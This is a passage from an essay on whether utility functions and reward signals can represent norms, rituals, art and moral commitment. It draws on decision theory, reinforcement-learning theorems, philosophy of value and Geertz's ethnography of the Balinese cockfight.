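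The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that without continuity, utility can become a list of numbers in order of priority. A person compares options by their first numbers, and looks at the second only if the first are equal. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend this to systems that act over many steps. They identify a condition under which a single reward number cannot represent the preferences and a pair is necessary. They also show that the best policies under such ordered lists keep many of the convenient properties of the best policies under a single reward.

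For most people, though, a large number probably represents their preferences more accurately than a strict order of priority. A singer who gave the mass absolute priority over money could never sell a recording, since each copy slightly raises the chance that an advertiser will misuse it. People who say that no sum would persuade them may be thinking of a direct offer rather than a tiny risk.

A norm can also limit what someone may do in pursuit of another aim. Suppose the choir's committee wants the largest possible audience, provided that sacred music makes up at least half the programme on average. It rejects a season of mostly film songs (1,000 listeners, 40 per cent sacred) in favour of a mixed season (600 listeners, 50 per cent sacred). Now suppose a coin toss will decide between whichever of these seasons the committee picks and an entirely sacred season with 200 listeners. Picking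 the film songs gives an average of 600 listeners and 70 per cent sacred music, while picking the mixed season gives 400 listeners and 75 per cent. Both options satisfy the rule, so the committee switches to the film songs.

Independence forbids this reversal because the sacred season is the same in both gambles. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to show that goals with a limit on an average can violate both independence and continuity. These violations come from the use of an average. If the committee judged each season separately and considered any season below half unacceptable, it could use an ordinary utility function with a heavy penalty for such seasons.

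### Sen's last apple

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen describes a guest whose choice depends on what else is available. If one apple is left in the fruit basket after dinner, he politely takes nothing, but if there are two, he takes one. The first choice implies that taking nothing has a higher utility for him than taking an apple, and the second implies the reverse. Both choices make sense because he likes apples but follows a norm against taking the last one.

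The philosopher John Broome had already argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that outcomes should count as different when they differ in a way that could justify preferring one to the other. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" are then separate outcomes, so the guest can rank the second above taking nothing and the first below it without contradiction.

This works, but the modeller has to decide how finely to describe the outcomes. Suppose the modeller records the entire menu each time. Ten dishes can form 1,023 different menus, which give 5,120 combinations of a dish and a menu that contains it. Since each combination occurs on only one menu, no two choices can contradict each other, and the model predicts no more than the function that gave 1 to exactly what happened. If the modeller records only whether something is the last of its kind, the model predicts that the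 guest will probably leave the last pear too. But the modeller had to learn some table manners to know that this was the detail to record.

The finer description also makes completeness harder to satisfy, because the guest must now compare taking the last apple with taking the same apple when another is left, although no basket could offer him both. He may well have an opinion about this, but nobody could learn it by watching him choose. Broome's method therefore preserves the claim that a utility function can represent a norm, but it relies on knowledge of the norm that the guest's ranking does not contain.

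### A rite that depends on what came first

Suppose an evening service counts as a rite only if it opens with a certain chant. A reading and then a hymn follow the chant. The singers think the chant and hymn together are better than silence, but that either alone is no better than silence, because it isn't the rite.

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to increase its reward, the reward usually depends only on the present state and action. Researchers call this a Markov reward. It cannot represent a preference for a rite made up of a chant and a hymn if the whole rite is better than silence but neither part is better than silence on its own. Let silence earn 0, the chant c and the hymn h. Then c and h must each be at most 0, so their sum, the reward for the whole rite, is also at most 0. Discounting later rewards does not help, because it only multiplies h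 by a positive fraction.

One bit of memory is enough to fix this. The description of the present state can include whether the singers have sung the chant, and the hymn then earns a reward of 1 if they have and 0 if they haven't. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) has a similar example, in which food earns a reward only if the person has washed their hands and not dirtied them since. It also presents algorithms that a system can use to learn which facts about the past it needs to track.

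*Reward Machines* (2020) describes a general device for this purpose. A reward machine has a fixed number of internal states, moves between them as events occur, and gives a reward that depends on its current state. The machine for the rite would have one state for "not yet opened" and one for "opened". A machine with only one state is an ordinary Markov reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the machine adds just enough memory to make the reward Markov again, so standard learning algorithms can use it. The paper also extends the device to rewards that vary at random, which the original could not represent.

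The number of values a utility function must specify depends on how many facts matter and how they combine. If a rite's value depends on n yes-or-no facts, such as whether someone lit the candles or whether the priest was ordained, there are up to 2<sup>n</sup> combinations, and each may need its own value. Ten facts give up to 1,024 combinations, and thirty give up to about a billion. This growth helps to explain why Edelman and colleagues worried about "impractically large state spaces".

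A model can sometimes encode a ritual without storing everything that has happened. If a service has thirty steps in a fixed order, the model needs to track only how far the service has got and whether anything has gone wrong, which takes about thirty states. A strict liturgy may therefore be easier to encode than a loose custom with fewer requirements. Storing the entire past takes far more states. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with their length. With ten possibilities at each step, twenty steps allow 10<sup>20</sup> histories. But for the problem the paper studies, combining several aims with different discount rates, storing one extra number for each aim is enough.

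### What the theorems on reward establish

Much of reinforcement learning rests on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested this by imagining a designer who must convey a task to a learner through a Markov reward. The task might be a set of acceptable policies (rules that fix an action for each state), a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of events. For each kind of task, they proved that there are combinations of task and environment for which no Markov reward works.

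One of their examples is the task of always moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. Another, which they present with two abstract states and two actions, has a musical equivalent. Suppose custom requires the two verses of a hymn to contrast, one loud and one soft, in either order. A Markov reward pays for each verse separately:

- The contrasting performances earn loud₁ + soft₂ and soft₁ + loud₂.
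- The uniform performances earn loud₁ + loud₂ and soft₁ + soft₂.

If a utility function adds up separate rewards for each verse, the two contrasting performances have the same combined total as the two uniform ones, so they cannot both score higher than the uniform ones. Contrast is a property of the whole hymn, and no set of rewards for separate verses can express a preference for it.

To find out how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. They drew 200 sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more frequent as the acceptable policies in a set differed more. Human customs are not random sets of policies, so we can infer little from these frequencies about how often a custom would have no suitable reward. For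 small, fully specified problems, Abel and colleagues provide efficient algorithms that either construct a suitable reward or establish that none exists. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when a Markov reward is enough. They begin with preferences over histories, meaning complete sequences of what a system observes and does. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a reward exists. At each step, it equals the amount by which that step raised the utility of the history so far, but calculating it generally requires a perfect memory of everything that has happened.

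For a Markov reward, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take any two possible futures, A and B, and put the same event t in front of both. The axiom requires the difference in utility between them to change only by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the event but not on the futures:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Let t be the opening chant, A the hymn and B silence. Without the chant, the hymn is no better than silence, so the difference on the right is 0. With the chant, the hymn completes the rite, so the difference on the left might be 1, and no value of γ(t) can make the two sides equal. More generally, a Markov reward cannot represent an event that gives later events a value they would otherwise lack, unless the description of the state includes that event. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms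 are necessary and sufficient, and have published a computer-checkable version of the proof.

Bowling and colleagues also found that some of the earlier counterexamples matter less than others. In one, Alice cares what Bob would do in a state he can never reach, although this doesn't affect anything that happens. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences from the start. The example behind the contrasting verses violates the fifth axiom, and here too adding information to the state solves the problem.

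*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markovian reward to express three kinds of task: those with several objectives, those sensitive to risk, and "modal" ones, which concern what could happen as well as what does. A singer who wants to remain free to leave her job, even if she never does, has a modal goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis excludes goals with incomparable or incommensurable values.

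*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists ways to specify goals, several of which can express more than a Markov reward can. These include ordered lists of rewards, constraints, programs that produce rewards, and temporal logic, in which a designer can write a condition such as "the hymn, but only after the chant". Abel and Ho treat the choice as a trade-off, since a Markov reward expresses less but fits efficient methods of planning and learning.

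These limits apply only to rewards that a system adds up moment by moment. A utility function over whole services can give 1 to the chant followed by the hymn and 0 to everything else. A reward model that scores a chatbot's complete answer can likewise reward a contrast between its first and last paragraphs. The theorems are therefore a good argument against one widely used reward format, but they don't show that numbers cannot represent a rite.

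### Why behaviour does not settle what someone wants

Even if some function describes the singer's preferences well, an observer may be unable to tell which one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide any explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which contains what a person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions, with whatever mistakes and biases the person has. They show that even an observer who knew what the singer would do in every situation could not work out what she wants, because any reward function will produce exactly her behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner.

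For instance, three odd explanations all fit the singer perfectly:

- She wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- She wants to do precisely what she does, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid precisely what she does, and always fails.

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule these out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and by this measure the three are among the simplest available, because each is little more than a description of her behaviour. A sensible explanation, such as that she loves the music but underestimates how tired she will be on Thursday, has to specify her biases and their strength, so it is probably longer. This last step is an argument rather than a proof, since nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation. The proofs also assume a programming language that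 can perform certain basic operations in a few lines.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that, to understand one another as they do, people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that no amount of observation could have supplied these. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose one such assumption for machines, that apparent errors often come from a sensible use of limited time and attention. On this view, the singer forgetting a rehearsal in a busy week is weak evidence of what she wants, while a decision she has thought about for a month is much stronger.

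Any such assumption may vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. If the singer gives up a week's wages to sing at a cousin's funeral, one observer may infer that she wanted to sing, and another that she gave in to her family. Both could correctly predict that she will do the same at the next funeral, but they would disagree about whether an assistant acting for her should try to get her out of it.

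## Philosophical arguments about meaning and art

A singer who gives up a week's wages to sing at a cousin's funeral may say that she didn't want to go but felt she had to. An economist who infers preferences from choices has to disagree, because her going shows that she preferred to go. Several philosophers think that her remark could be literally true, and that a model that rules this out misdescribes her even if it predicts everything she does.

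### Sen on commitment

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen criticises the assumption that people pursue their own interest in every act, which the Victorian economist Francis Edgeworth had called the first principle of economics. Sen distinguishes two ways other people's troubles can move someone, sympathy and commitment. If hearing that strangers are being tortured makes a person ill, she feels sympathy, because her own welfare depends on theirs. If she feels no worse but thinks the torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, she shows commitment. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), Sen writes that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

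His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People sometimes do what they think right although they expect to be worse off for it.
2. Economists often use one ranking to stand both for what a person chooses and for what is good for her.
3. When she acts from commitment, no single ranking can be accurate on both counts.
4. An accurate account of her therefore needs more than one ranking.

Sen says that someone with only one all-purpose ranking would be close to "a social moron". He proposes adding a ranking of rankings. The singer could order the choir, the job and an empty evening in six ways, leaving ties aside, and she may have views about which ordering she would like to have. Two singers might both rank the job first, although one of them wishes she put the choir first. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* gives the example of someone who wishes she liked vegetarian food more and may turn down lamb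 for that reason.

Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that whether an act counts as commitment depends on the person's reason for choosing it, not on whether it left them worse off. The singer may expect to feel better after the funeral and still be acting out of commitment, provided that feeling better isn't why she goes. Sen accepted that observers therefore cannot establish how common commitment is by watching choices alone, and must also draw on introspection and discussion, a conclusion many economists would dislike.

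The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives what is probably the best reply, which is that economists should use "preference" for a person's ranking once she has taken everything into account, including her duties. In that sense the singer did prefer to go to the funeral, and commitment is compatible with a theory whose axioms don't refer to welfare. But if "preference" covers duty, satisfying someone's preferences no longer shows that she is better off, and anyone who acts on her behalf has to ask separately what is good for her. Sen's own proposal, a ranking of rankings, has a gap similar to the one he criticised in the work of the economist John Harsanyi, who gave each person both ethical and subjective preferences but no rule for cases where they conflict. We can use a ranking of rankings to describe which desires the singer would like to have, but not to predict which ones she will act on.

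### Taylor on worthy and unworthy desires

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor starts from the singer's wish to be a different sort of person. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, illustrates Taylor's main distinction, between weak and strong evaluation, with a day at the beach. A person choosing between vanilla and strawberry ice cream makes a weak evaluation, since the only question is which one she feels like. If a child is drowning, she makes a strong evaluation by judging the desire to save the child worthier than the desire to finish her ice cream.

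Taylor, in *The diversity of goods* (1982), offers a test for telling them apart, which is to ask what happens when someone sincerely loses interest. A person who no longer cares for strawberry has no reason to buy it, and nobody thinks less of her. A person who no longer cares whether children drown still has every reason to save them, and her indifference counts against her. Taylor applies the test to art as well. Someone who hears nothing more in Mozart than in his humdrum contemporaries is in some way insensitive, he thinks, whereas liking or disliking Bruckner is a matter of taste. (Admirers of Bruckner may want a word about where he drew the line.)

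From this he builds a case against any theory that puts all of a person's goals on one scale:

1. People regard some goals as higher than others, and they admire or despise one another accordingly.
2. The higher goal need not be the one they want most, or calling it "higher" would add nothing.
3. A ranking by strength of desire records only what they want most.
4. Such a ranking therefore omits a judgement that people use to understand and criticise their own desires.

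Taylor sees some of this judgement even in the amused respect people feel for a man who has won a contest by eating 22 pancakes, because he at least wanted to be first at something.

A defender can try to include these judgements in the utility function by counting the singer's motives as part of the outcome, so that singing because she hears why the music is good ranks above singing while waiting for it to end. This works only while her outlook stays the same. Suppose that over ten years she loses all interest in sacred music. Her old utility function implies that she has lost a great deal, while her new one implies that she has lost nothing. Nothing in either function shows which is the better guide, yet in Taylor's view losing interest can itself be a mistake.

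Taylor must then explain what the mistake is. Meijer reports that Taylor later held that strong evaluations "track some reality", which is a far more contested claim than that people make them. A theory of motivation does not need this claim. Explaining why the singer practises requires knowing that she thinks the music is worth the trouble, whether or not she is right.

The philosopher Owen Flanagan objects that if strong evaluation only requires ranking one's desires as better or worse, then a woman convinced of the superiority of her social class is a strong evaluator too. Meijer answers that Taylor means only goods that people ought to desire even if they do not. But a snob may see her own refinement as such a good. Flanagan's objection has some force against Taylor's ethics but very little against his account of motives, since snobbery has led many people to go to the opera.

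### Anderson on ways of valuing

Taylor's scale still runs from lower to higher, whereas the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. In a largely admiring review, *Making Sense of Value*, Piper (1996) explains that, on Anderson's theory, to value something for its own sake is to have a set of favourable attitudes towards it, such as awe, interest or concern. Norms determine which attitudes suit which objects. Parents who love their children feel proud when they do well and alarmed when they are in danger, and are disposed to rescue them. A father who felt proud but only mildly sorry about the danger would not love his child, and no amount of extra pride could make up for the missing alarm.

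If love is a pattern of responses, then asking how much someone values a thing is incomplete without specifying the way they value it. Anderson concludes that where goods have no common measure, it makes no sense to maximise their value. She adds that people can value something in a particular way only where a social practice supplies the norms for it. On this view, a person could not honour a retiring conductor on their own in a society with no toasts, speeches, deference or applause.

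Piper thinks that honour fits this claim better than most attitudes do, because honouring someone, like promising, is largely a public act. Other attitudes depend less on shared forms. Piper describes a television commercial in which a man takes a woman to a candlelit dinner and hands her a jewel box. She opens it expecting a ring and finds a ceramic pin with a clown's face on it. The man has failed to express what he feels, but he may still feel it. Piper also asks how anyone could invent a new way of expressing love or admiration if having the attitude required an existing one. Anderson herself says that people whose society lacks suitable norms should create some, so they must be able to have the attitude first. This matters for art because composers have often had something to express before their listeners could recognise it.

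A person can value things in different ways and still rank them. The singer may respect her conductor, love her daughter and be in awe of a motet, and still know immediately that she would leave the concert if her daughter were in hospital. A utility function can record that preference. But ranking her daughter above the motet does not imply that she would defend her daughter against an insult or sit through the motet in silence. A modeller could add each of these responses as a further outcome, but would first have to learn the norms behind them, as with Sen's last apple.

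### The price of a friendship

Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, imagines an eccentric billionaire who offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with a woman called Eve. Most people would refuse such an offer, and would resent the suggestion that they might accept. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz had drawn a surprising conclusion from reactions like these. As Chang reconstructs it, his argument goes like this:

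1. By the conventions of our society, refusing the offer and resenting it are part of being a friend.
2. These reactions express a high regard for friendship, so a friend must hold some belief about friendship and money that makes sense of them.
3. She cannot believe that money is better than friendship, or exactly as good, since neither belief would express that regard.
4. She cannot believe that friendship is better either, because then she should be happy to buy a friend, and she isn't.
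5. She must therefore believe that friendship and money are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

Raz infers that friendship and money are incomparable for anyone capable of friendship. On this view, someone who says that money matters more to him than friends is not mistaken, but he cannot have friends.

Raz acknowledges that people move away from their friends for better-paid jobs. He thinks that selling a friendship directly carries a meaning that moving away does not, because a job and a friendship compete legitimately for room in a person's life. A choir singer could likewise miss a season for the sake of her career without insulting anybody, but she would insult all the altos if she took cash to stop speaking to them.

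Chang replies that a friend can surely believe her friendship is worth more than a dollar. She also finds it implausible that someone who has never thought about comparability could discover, by answering a philosopher's question, that she has never had a friend. Chang suggests that Raz and Anderson mistook an emphatic comparison for incomparability.

This seems right about the belief that Raz attributes to friends. But his observation that friends refuse to name a price still stands, and it creates a practical difficulty for the utility model. A utility function can give "sold a friend" a very low score, but the usual way to find that score is to ask what sum or gamble would be just as good. This procedure is harmless for jobs, as when it placed the singer's job on a scale between the choir and an empty evening, but a friend who seriously asks the question about a friendship has already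 done it some damage.

Elsewhere Chang has argued that two goods can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and by the small-improvement argument they are not equals. She then imagines Talentlessi, a very bad artist who is plainly less creative than Mozart, improving in small steps until he is Michelangelo's equal. Chang argues that no single small step could turn an artist who is comparable with Mozart into one who is not, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. She calls their relation being "on a par".

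Arguments by small steps often fail, as in the puzzle of which grain of sand turns a pile into a heap, and Broome suspects that such cases involve vagueness rather than a new relation. The dispute makes only a modest difference to the utility model. A set of utility functions can leave the two artists unranked, but it cannot represent the difference between "on a par" and "incomparable". Chang thinks the two call for different responses, because people can still choose for a reason between goods that are on a par.

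### Pleasure and practice in art

According to aesthetic hedonism, long the standard view among philosophers of art, a work's aesthetic value consists in the pleasure it can give. Careful versions count only the pleasure of people who understand the work and attend to it for its own sake. The view would explain why beauty seems to give people reasons to act, since everyone has some reason to seek pleasure. It also fits Bentham's hedonism, and it would let modellers measure what matters about a concert by how much the audience enjoyed it.

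The philosopher Dominic McIver Lopes attacks this hedonist view in *Being for Beauty* (2018). He points out that people do more for aesthetic reasons than sit in an audience. They also edit, restore, conduct, collect, teach and lay out gardens, and most of them are specialists. An editor might spend a month deciding whether a sharp belongs in a sixteenth-century alto part. She may enjoy either version equally, and perhaps no listener will notice the difference, but she still has an aesthetic reason to get it right, which hedonism explains badly. Lopes argues instead that such reasons arise within a practice that has its own standards, and that acting on them well is an achievement by those standards. The standards differ between practices, so singing without vibrato can be a merit in Renaissance polyphony and a fault in Puccini.

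A hedonist can answer that the editor has reason to care about the sharp only because editions like hers make good performances possible, and those performances give pleasure, just as a goalkeeper has reason to train because of the coming match. If polyphony stopped pleasing anyone, it would be hard to say why she should go on. Lopes could concede that pleasure draws people into a practice and helps to keep it alive, while denying that it settles what counts as doing the thing well. The hedonist seems stronger on which practices will survive, since pleasure is a reasonable first guess there, but Lopes seems stronger on what counts as doing them well, since pleasure doesn't help the editor decide about the sharp.

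Neither theory contradicts the representation theorem, since an editor can prefer the correct note as consistently as she prefers tea to coffee. But if Lopes is right, a fact about the practice makes the note correct, and no list of her preferences contains that fact. A modeller who asked a thousand listeners would then learn which version they liked, but not whether it was correct.

### Games and borrowed goals

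In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen separates the goal of a game, which is what the players try to bring about, from their purpose in playing it. Some people play because they value winning. Others engage in what he calls striving play, where they temporarily take on the goal of winning in order to experience the struggle. In Twister, for example, the fun lies in falling over, but only for players who are trying to stay upright.

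A striving player doesn't care about winning itself, but during the game she moves like someone who wants above all to win. An observer who infers her values from her moves will therefore get them wrong. A helper who relied on that observer might whisper the answers to her during a quiz, and she would win but no longer enjoy the evening. Much music-making has the same structure. A choir may happily spend an hour struggling through a facsimile without bar lines even though a clean modern edition is available.

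Economists can model a game player's motives with two utility functions. One covers whole evenings and explains why she plays, and the other is temporary and covers her moves within the game. The model makes good predictions, for instance that she will look for well-matched opponents, refuse to cheat and lose cheerfully. These predictions depend on treating her as someone who can adopt a goal and later drop it, and an observer has to watch her outside the game as well to know which goals are temporary.

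### Value capture

Sometimes people fail to let go of the goal. Nguyen calls it "value capture" when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that presents a simplified version of them, usually a number, and comes to be guided by that version instead. A man buys a step counter for his health and ends up caring about the step count itself. Students come to care about grades, and academics about citations. A choir that enters a competition marked out of 100 might, after a few years, choose its repertoire for the marks. Its members might eventually sincerely feel that the season that earned 91 was better than the one that earned 87.

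Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This differs from value capture, in which a choir that receives marks for its singing no longer wants anything the marks leave out. A choir affected only by Goodhart's law still wants to make good music and can notice that the marks have become misleading.

Nguyen's reasoning is the main philosophical ground for the claim that acting on a utility model damages culture:

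1. Much of what people value is hard to put into words, and they refine it as they go along.
2. Large institutions need measures that strangers can compare across many places, so they strip out whatever depends on local knowledge.
3. People who live with such a measure tend to adopt it as their own goal, because it is clear and public and makes decisions easier.
4. Once they do, they stop responding to the values that the measure omits.
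5. A measure can therefore make people's values poorer without anyone forcing them or deceiving them.

Whether and how often people adopt measures in this way is an empirical question. Nguyen relies partly on the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who found that American law schools reorganised much of their work around a magazine's rankings. That is good evidence about published rankings, but little evidence about utility theory. The singer could satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms all her life without seeing a number. Value capture requires someone to turn a thin model of what she wants into a score, and then show her the score or reward her by it. The argument therefore supports a narrower version of the damage claim, which is about simple public measures rather than the mathematics of preference.

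It also raises the question of by whose standards the result counts as damage. The captured choir is content, so by its present preferences it has lost nothing. Its earlier preferences are not a safe standard either, because learning also changes people's values, as Agnes Callard and L. A. Paul have discussed, and nobody thinks that a teenager who comes to love polyphony has been harmed. Nguyen answers that an institution designs its measure for its own purposes, so a person who adopts it takes on a value that was not tailored to her. If it suits her badly, she cannot alter it, because someone else controls the formula. A good conductor's standards differ because the singers can argue with her and she can change her mind, though the difference shrinks if the conductor is tyrannical.

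### Restating moral views as rankings

Defenders of utility-maximising models can respond to most of these arguments by including whatever the critics care about in the outcomes. Moral philosophers have developed a version of this response called consequentialising. They start with any moral view, even one opposed to calculation, and identify which acts it permits in each situation. They then rank the possible outcomes so that the permitted acts are always the ones with the best outcomes. If this succeeds, an agent who maximises according to that ranking will do exactly what the moral view requires.

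Suppose the singer has promised to sing on Sunday, and that if she breaks her promise, two other singers will keep promises they would otherwise have broken. Under a ranking that counts every broken promise equally, one broken promise is better than two, so she should break hers. Many people think she should sing regardless. The ranking can be made to match their view by scoring her own broken promise −3 and anyone else's −1. Singing then scores −2 and not singing scores −3, so she sings. Each of the other singers needs a separate ranking that gives more weight to that singer's own promises. If she also shouldn't break one promise today to stop herself breaking two next month, the weights have to depend on the date as well.

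The philosopher Campbell Brown showed in 2011 that the method cannot represent some moral views, including those that allow genuine dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong. No ranking can reproduce that verdict, because one of the acts will always rank best or tie for best.

In 1982 Taylor anticipated the attempt to count whatever matters about an act as one of its consequences. He thought that "consequences" either covers everything that could matter, in which case the word has lost its meaning, or leaves out acts that people value for what they express. His example is integrity, which consists in a person's words and deeds being true to what she finds important, whatever follows from them. A defender may count "she acted with integrity" as part of the outcome, as Broome's finer descriptions allow, and accept that the theory then rules nothing out.

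Consequentialising can usually reproduce a moral view's verdicts by ranking outcomes, but it gets the order of explanation backwards. The philosopher uses the moral view to construct the ranking, then offers the ranking as the reason for the verdict. Anderson similarly argues that it makes sense to value most states of affairs only because it makes sense to care about the people, animals and things in them. The singer visits a sick friend for the friend's sake, and it would be odd to say that she is trying to bring about a world that contains one more visit.

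### Art and saving lives

Defenders can instead appeal to scarcity. Money spent on a choir cannot also buy mosquito nets, whether or not their values are incommensurable. Becca Rothfeld and the philosopher Richard Chappell argued over this after Rothfeld reviewed David Edmonds's *Death in a Shallow Pond* (2025) for the Washington Post. The book is about Peter Singer's argument that failing to give to the distant poor is like letting a child drown to save one's shoes, and about the effective altruists it inspired.

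Rothfeld wrote that effective altruists seem oblivious to many goods, including the arts. She conceded that "No one is dying of not reading Proust", but said many people lead shallower lives because the arts are out of their reach. She asked whether we should merely save as many lives as possible or also try to enrich them. In *When, exactly, should we prioritize the arts over saving lives?*, Chappell replied that the word "also" makes it sound as if we could enrich lives without saving fewer. The Against Malaria Foundation saves a child's life for about $5,000, so the $50,000 granted to a choir could instead save about ten children. Chappell does not rule out such a grant, and he now thinks reducing risks to humanity's survival is even more important than saving individual lives. But he demands that critics state what their priorities would sacrifice and explain why they are worth it.

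The demand is fair, and Rothfeld's question does avoid it. But Chappell treats her as offering only a mood, and passes too quickly over her other argument, which she takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Williams held that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, and that someone who views her own moral feelings from the outside loses her sense of who she is. Chappell calls this self-indulgence, but it is closer to Taylor's point about integrity, and the fact that money is limited does not answer it.

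Drawing on a reading of Nietzsche, Chappell has also sketched a movement called Effective Aesthetics, which would rank cultural excellence above comfort. Its members would search the world's poorest regions for undiscovered Beethovens, keep the great museums and opera houses going, care much less about animal suffering, and worry a great deal about a future full of contented people who make nothing of value. Chappell thinks this view is mistaken, mainly because it dismisses suffering. But the sketch helps to separate two complaints that critics of effective altruism tend to combine: that altruists rank the wrong things first, and that they rank and maximise at all. Effective Aesthetics would address only the first complaint, because it also ranks and maximises.

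A commenter on Chappell's reply proposed asking the beneficiaries whether they would like more soup or more Proust. Asking works well for soup, but people who have never had the chance to enjoy a difficult novel are poorly placed to say what they are missing. Yet a donor who overrules them for that reason is telling hungry people that she knows better, which is roughly what Chappell accuses Rothfeld of doing.

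Because resources are scarce, people must choose between funding art and saving lives. This alone does not mean that they need a common measure for the two, but there is a respectable argument that they do. Suppose one foundation spends $5,000 on a single concert when it could have saved a life, while another cancels ten cheaper concerts to save one life. Together they produce one concert and save one life. If the first had saved the life and the second had kept its concerts, they would have produced ten concerts and still saved one life. Anyone who cares about both goods therefore has a reason to trade them at roughly the same rate everywhere, because inconsistent rates waste one or the other.

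The argument doesn't establish what the rate should be. It also holds only if one concert is as good as another, which is false if the $5,000 concert sustains the only choir that still knows a particular repertoire. David Wiggins, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, calls two values incommensurable if there is "no general way" in which they trade off across the whole range of situations. Values that are incommensurable in this sense can still have sensible rates in ordinary cases, such as one more performance of the *Messiah* in a city that already has twelve. A council that has to decide between a clinic and its last choir can compare the two, argue about them, vote and defend the result with reasons, without committing itself to any number of choral services that would be worth a life.

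## What ethnography and social theory say about motives

Suppose an economist who had never come across a choir had a complete record of one singer's week, including every time, place and payment. The record would show that on Thursday she stood in a cold building for two hours with 29 other people and made long vowel sounds. It would not show whether they were holding a service, rehearsing for one or testing the acoustics, and she would give a different reason for each.

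Anthropologists try to find out what an act counts as for the people who do it, usually by living among them for months or years. In *Thick Description*, Geertz took an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys each briefly close one eye, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A third boy does the same to make fun of the wink. A camera would record the same movement three times. A statistician with enough recordings might notice that some of these movements tend to come before practical jokes, but she would still need one of the boys to explain what a wink is.

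### The Balinese cockfight

In April 1958 Geertz and his wife Hildred, also an anthropologist, moved to a Balinese village of about 500 people, who politely ignored them. About ten days later, police raided an illegal cockfight that the villagers had organised to raise money for a school, and the couple ran with everyone else. The villagers found this very funny and began talking to them. Geertz's *Deep Play* (1972, reprinted in 2005) describes what he then learned about cockfighting.

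Two cocks fitted with steel spurs four or five inches long fight in a ring, and one is usually dead within five minutes. Their owners make a central bet against each other at even money, each with a stake pooled with several allies. Spectators make smaller bets among themselves, always at odds, from 10 to 9 up to 2 to 1. In the 57 matches for which Geertz had reliable figures, the central bet ranged from 15 to 500 ringgits and averaged 85, when a labourer earned about 3 ringgits a day. The average central bet was therefore about four weeks' wages, in an area that held fights every two or three days.

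Bentham used the term "deep play" for gambling at stakes so high that it is irrational for both sides. If each extra pound matters a little less to a man than the one before, and he bets £500 of his £1,000 at even money, he would lose more utility by falling to £500 than he would gain by rising to £1,500. If his utility is the square root of his wealth, keeping his £1,000 gives him 31.6, while the bet gives him 30.5 on average. That is the same as having £933 for certain, so taking the bet is as bad for him as losing £67. His opponent is in the same position, so Bentham thought the law should stop them both. The Balinese bettors had slightly worse terms, because the umpire and the sponsors kept about a tenth of the winner's receipts.

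Geertz argues that in the larger matches men stake their honour and dignity along with their money, and that the money matters partly because losing it hurts. In his phrase, they "put their money where their status is". He supports this with an account of who bets. Women do not watch the fights. They play roulette and dice at stalls around the edge, along with children and the very poor. Men of slightly higher standing bet on small matches, and the leading men of the village own the cocks in the big ones. These leading men despise the few addicts who come mainly for the money, and take their money by luring them into bad bets.

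Four large descent groups competed for influence in the village, and their rivalries governed the betting:

- A man almost never bets against a cock from his own kin group, and in a big match he nearly always backs it, whatever he thinks of its chances.
- If his kin have no cock in the fight, he backs an allied group's. Against another village, he backs his own village's.
- He may borrow money for a bet from a friend, but never from the man he is betting against.
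- Two men who have formally stopped speaking bet heavily against each other, and one may signal a reconciliation by backing the other's bird.
- A man with equal loyalties to both sides goes off for a cup of coffee.

In Balinese cockfighting, the word for betting against one's own side also means "pardon me", and such a bet in a big match can begin a formal breach between two men. A ledger would record that someone had put 20 ringgits on the speckled cock, but not what the bet meant to the two men.

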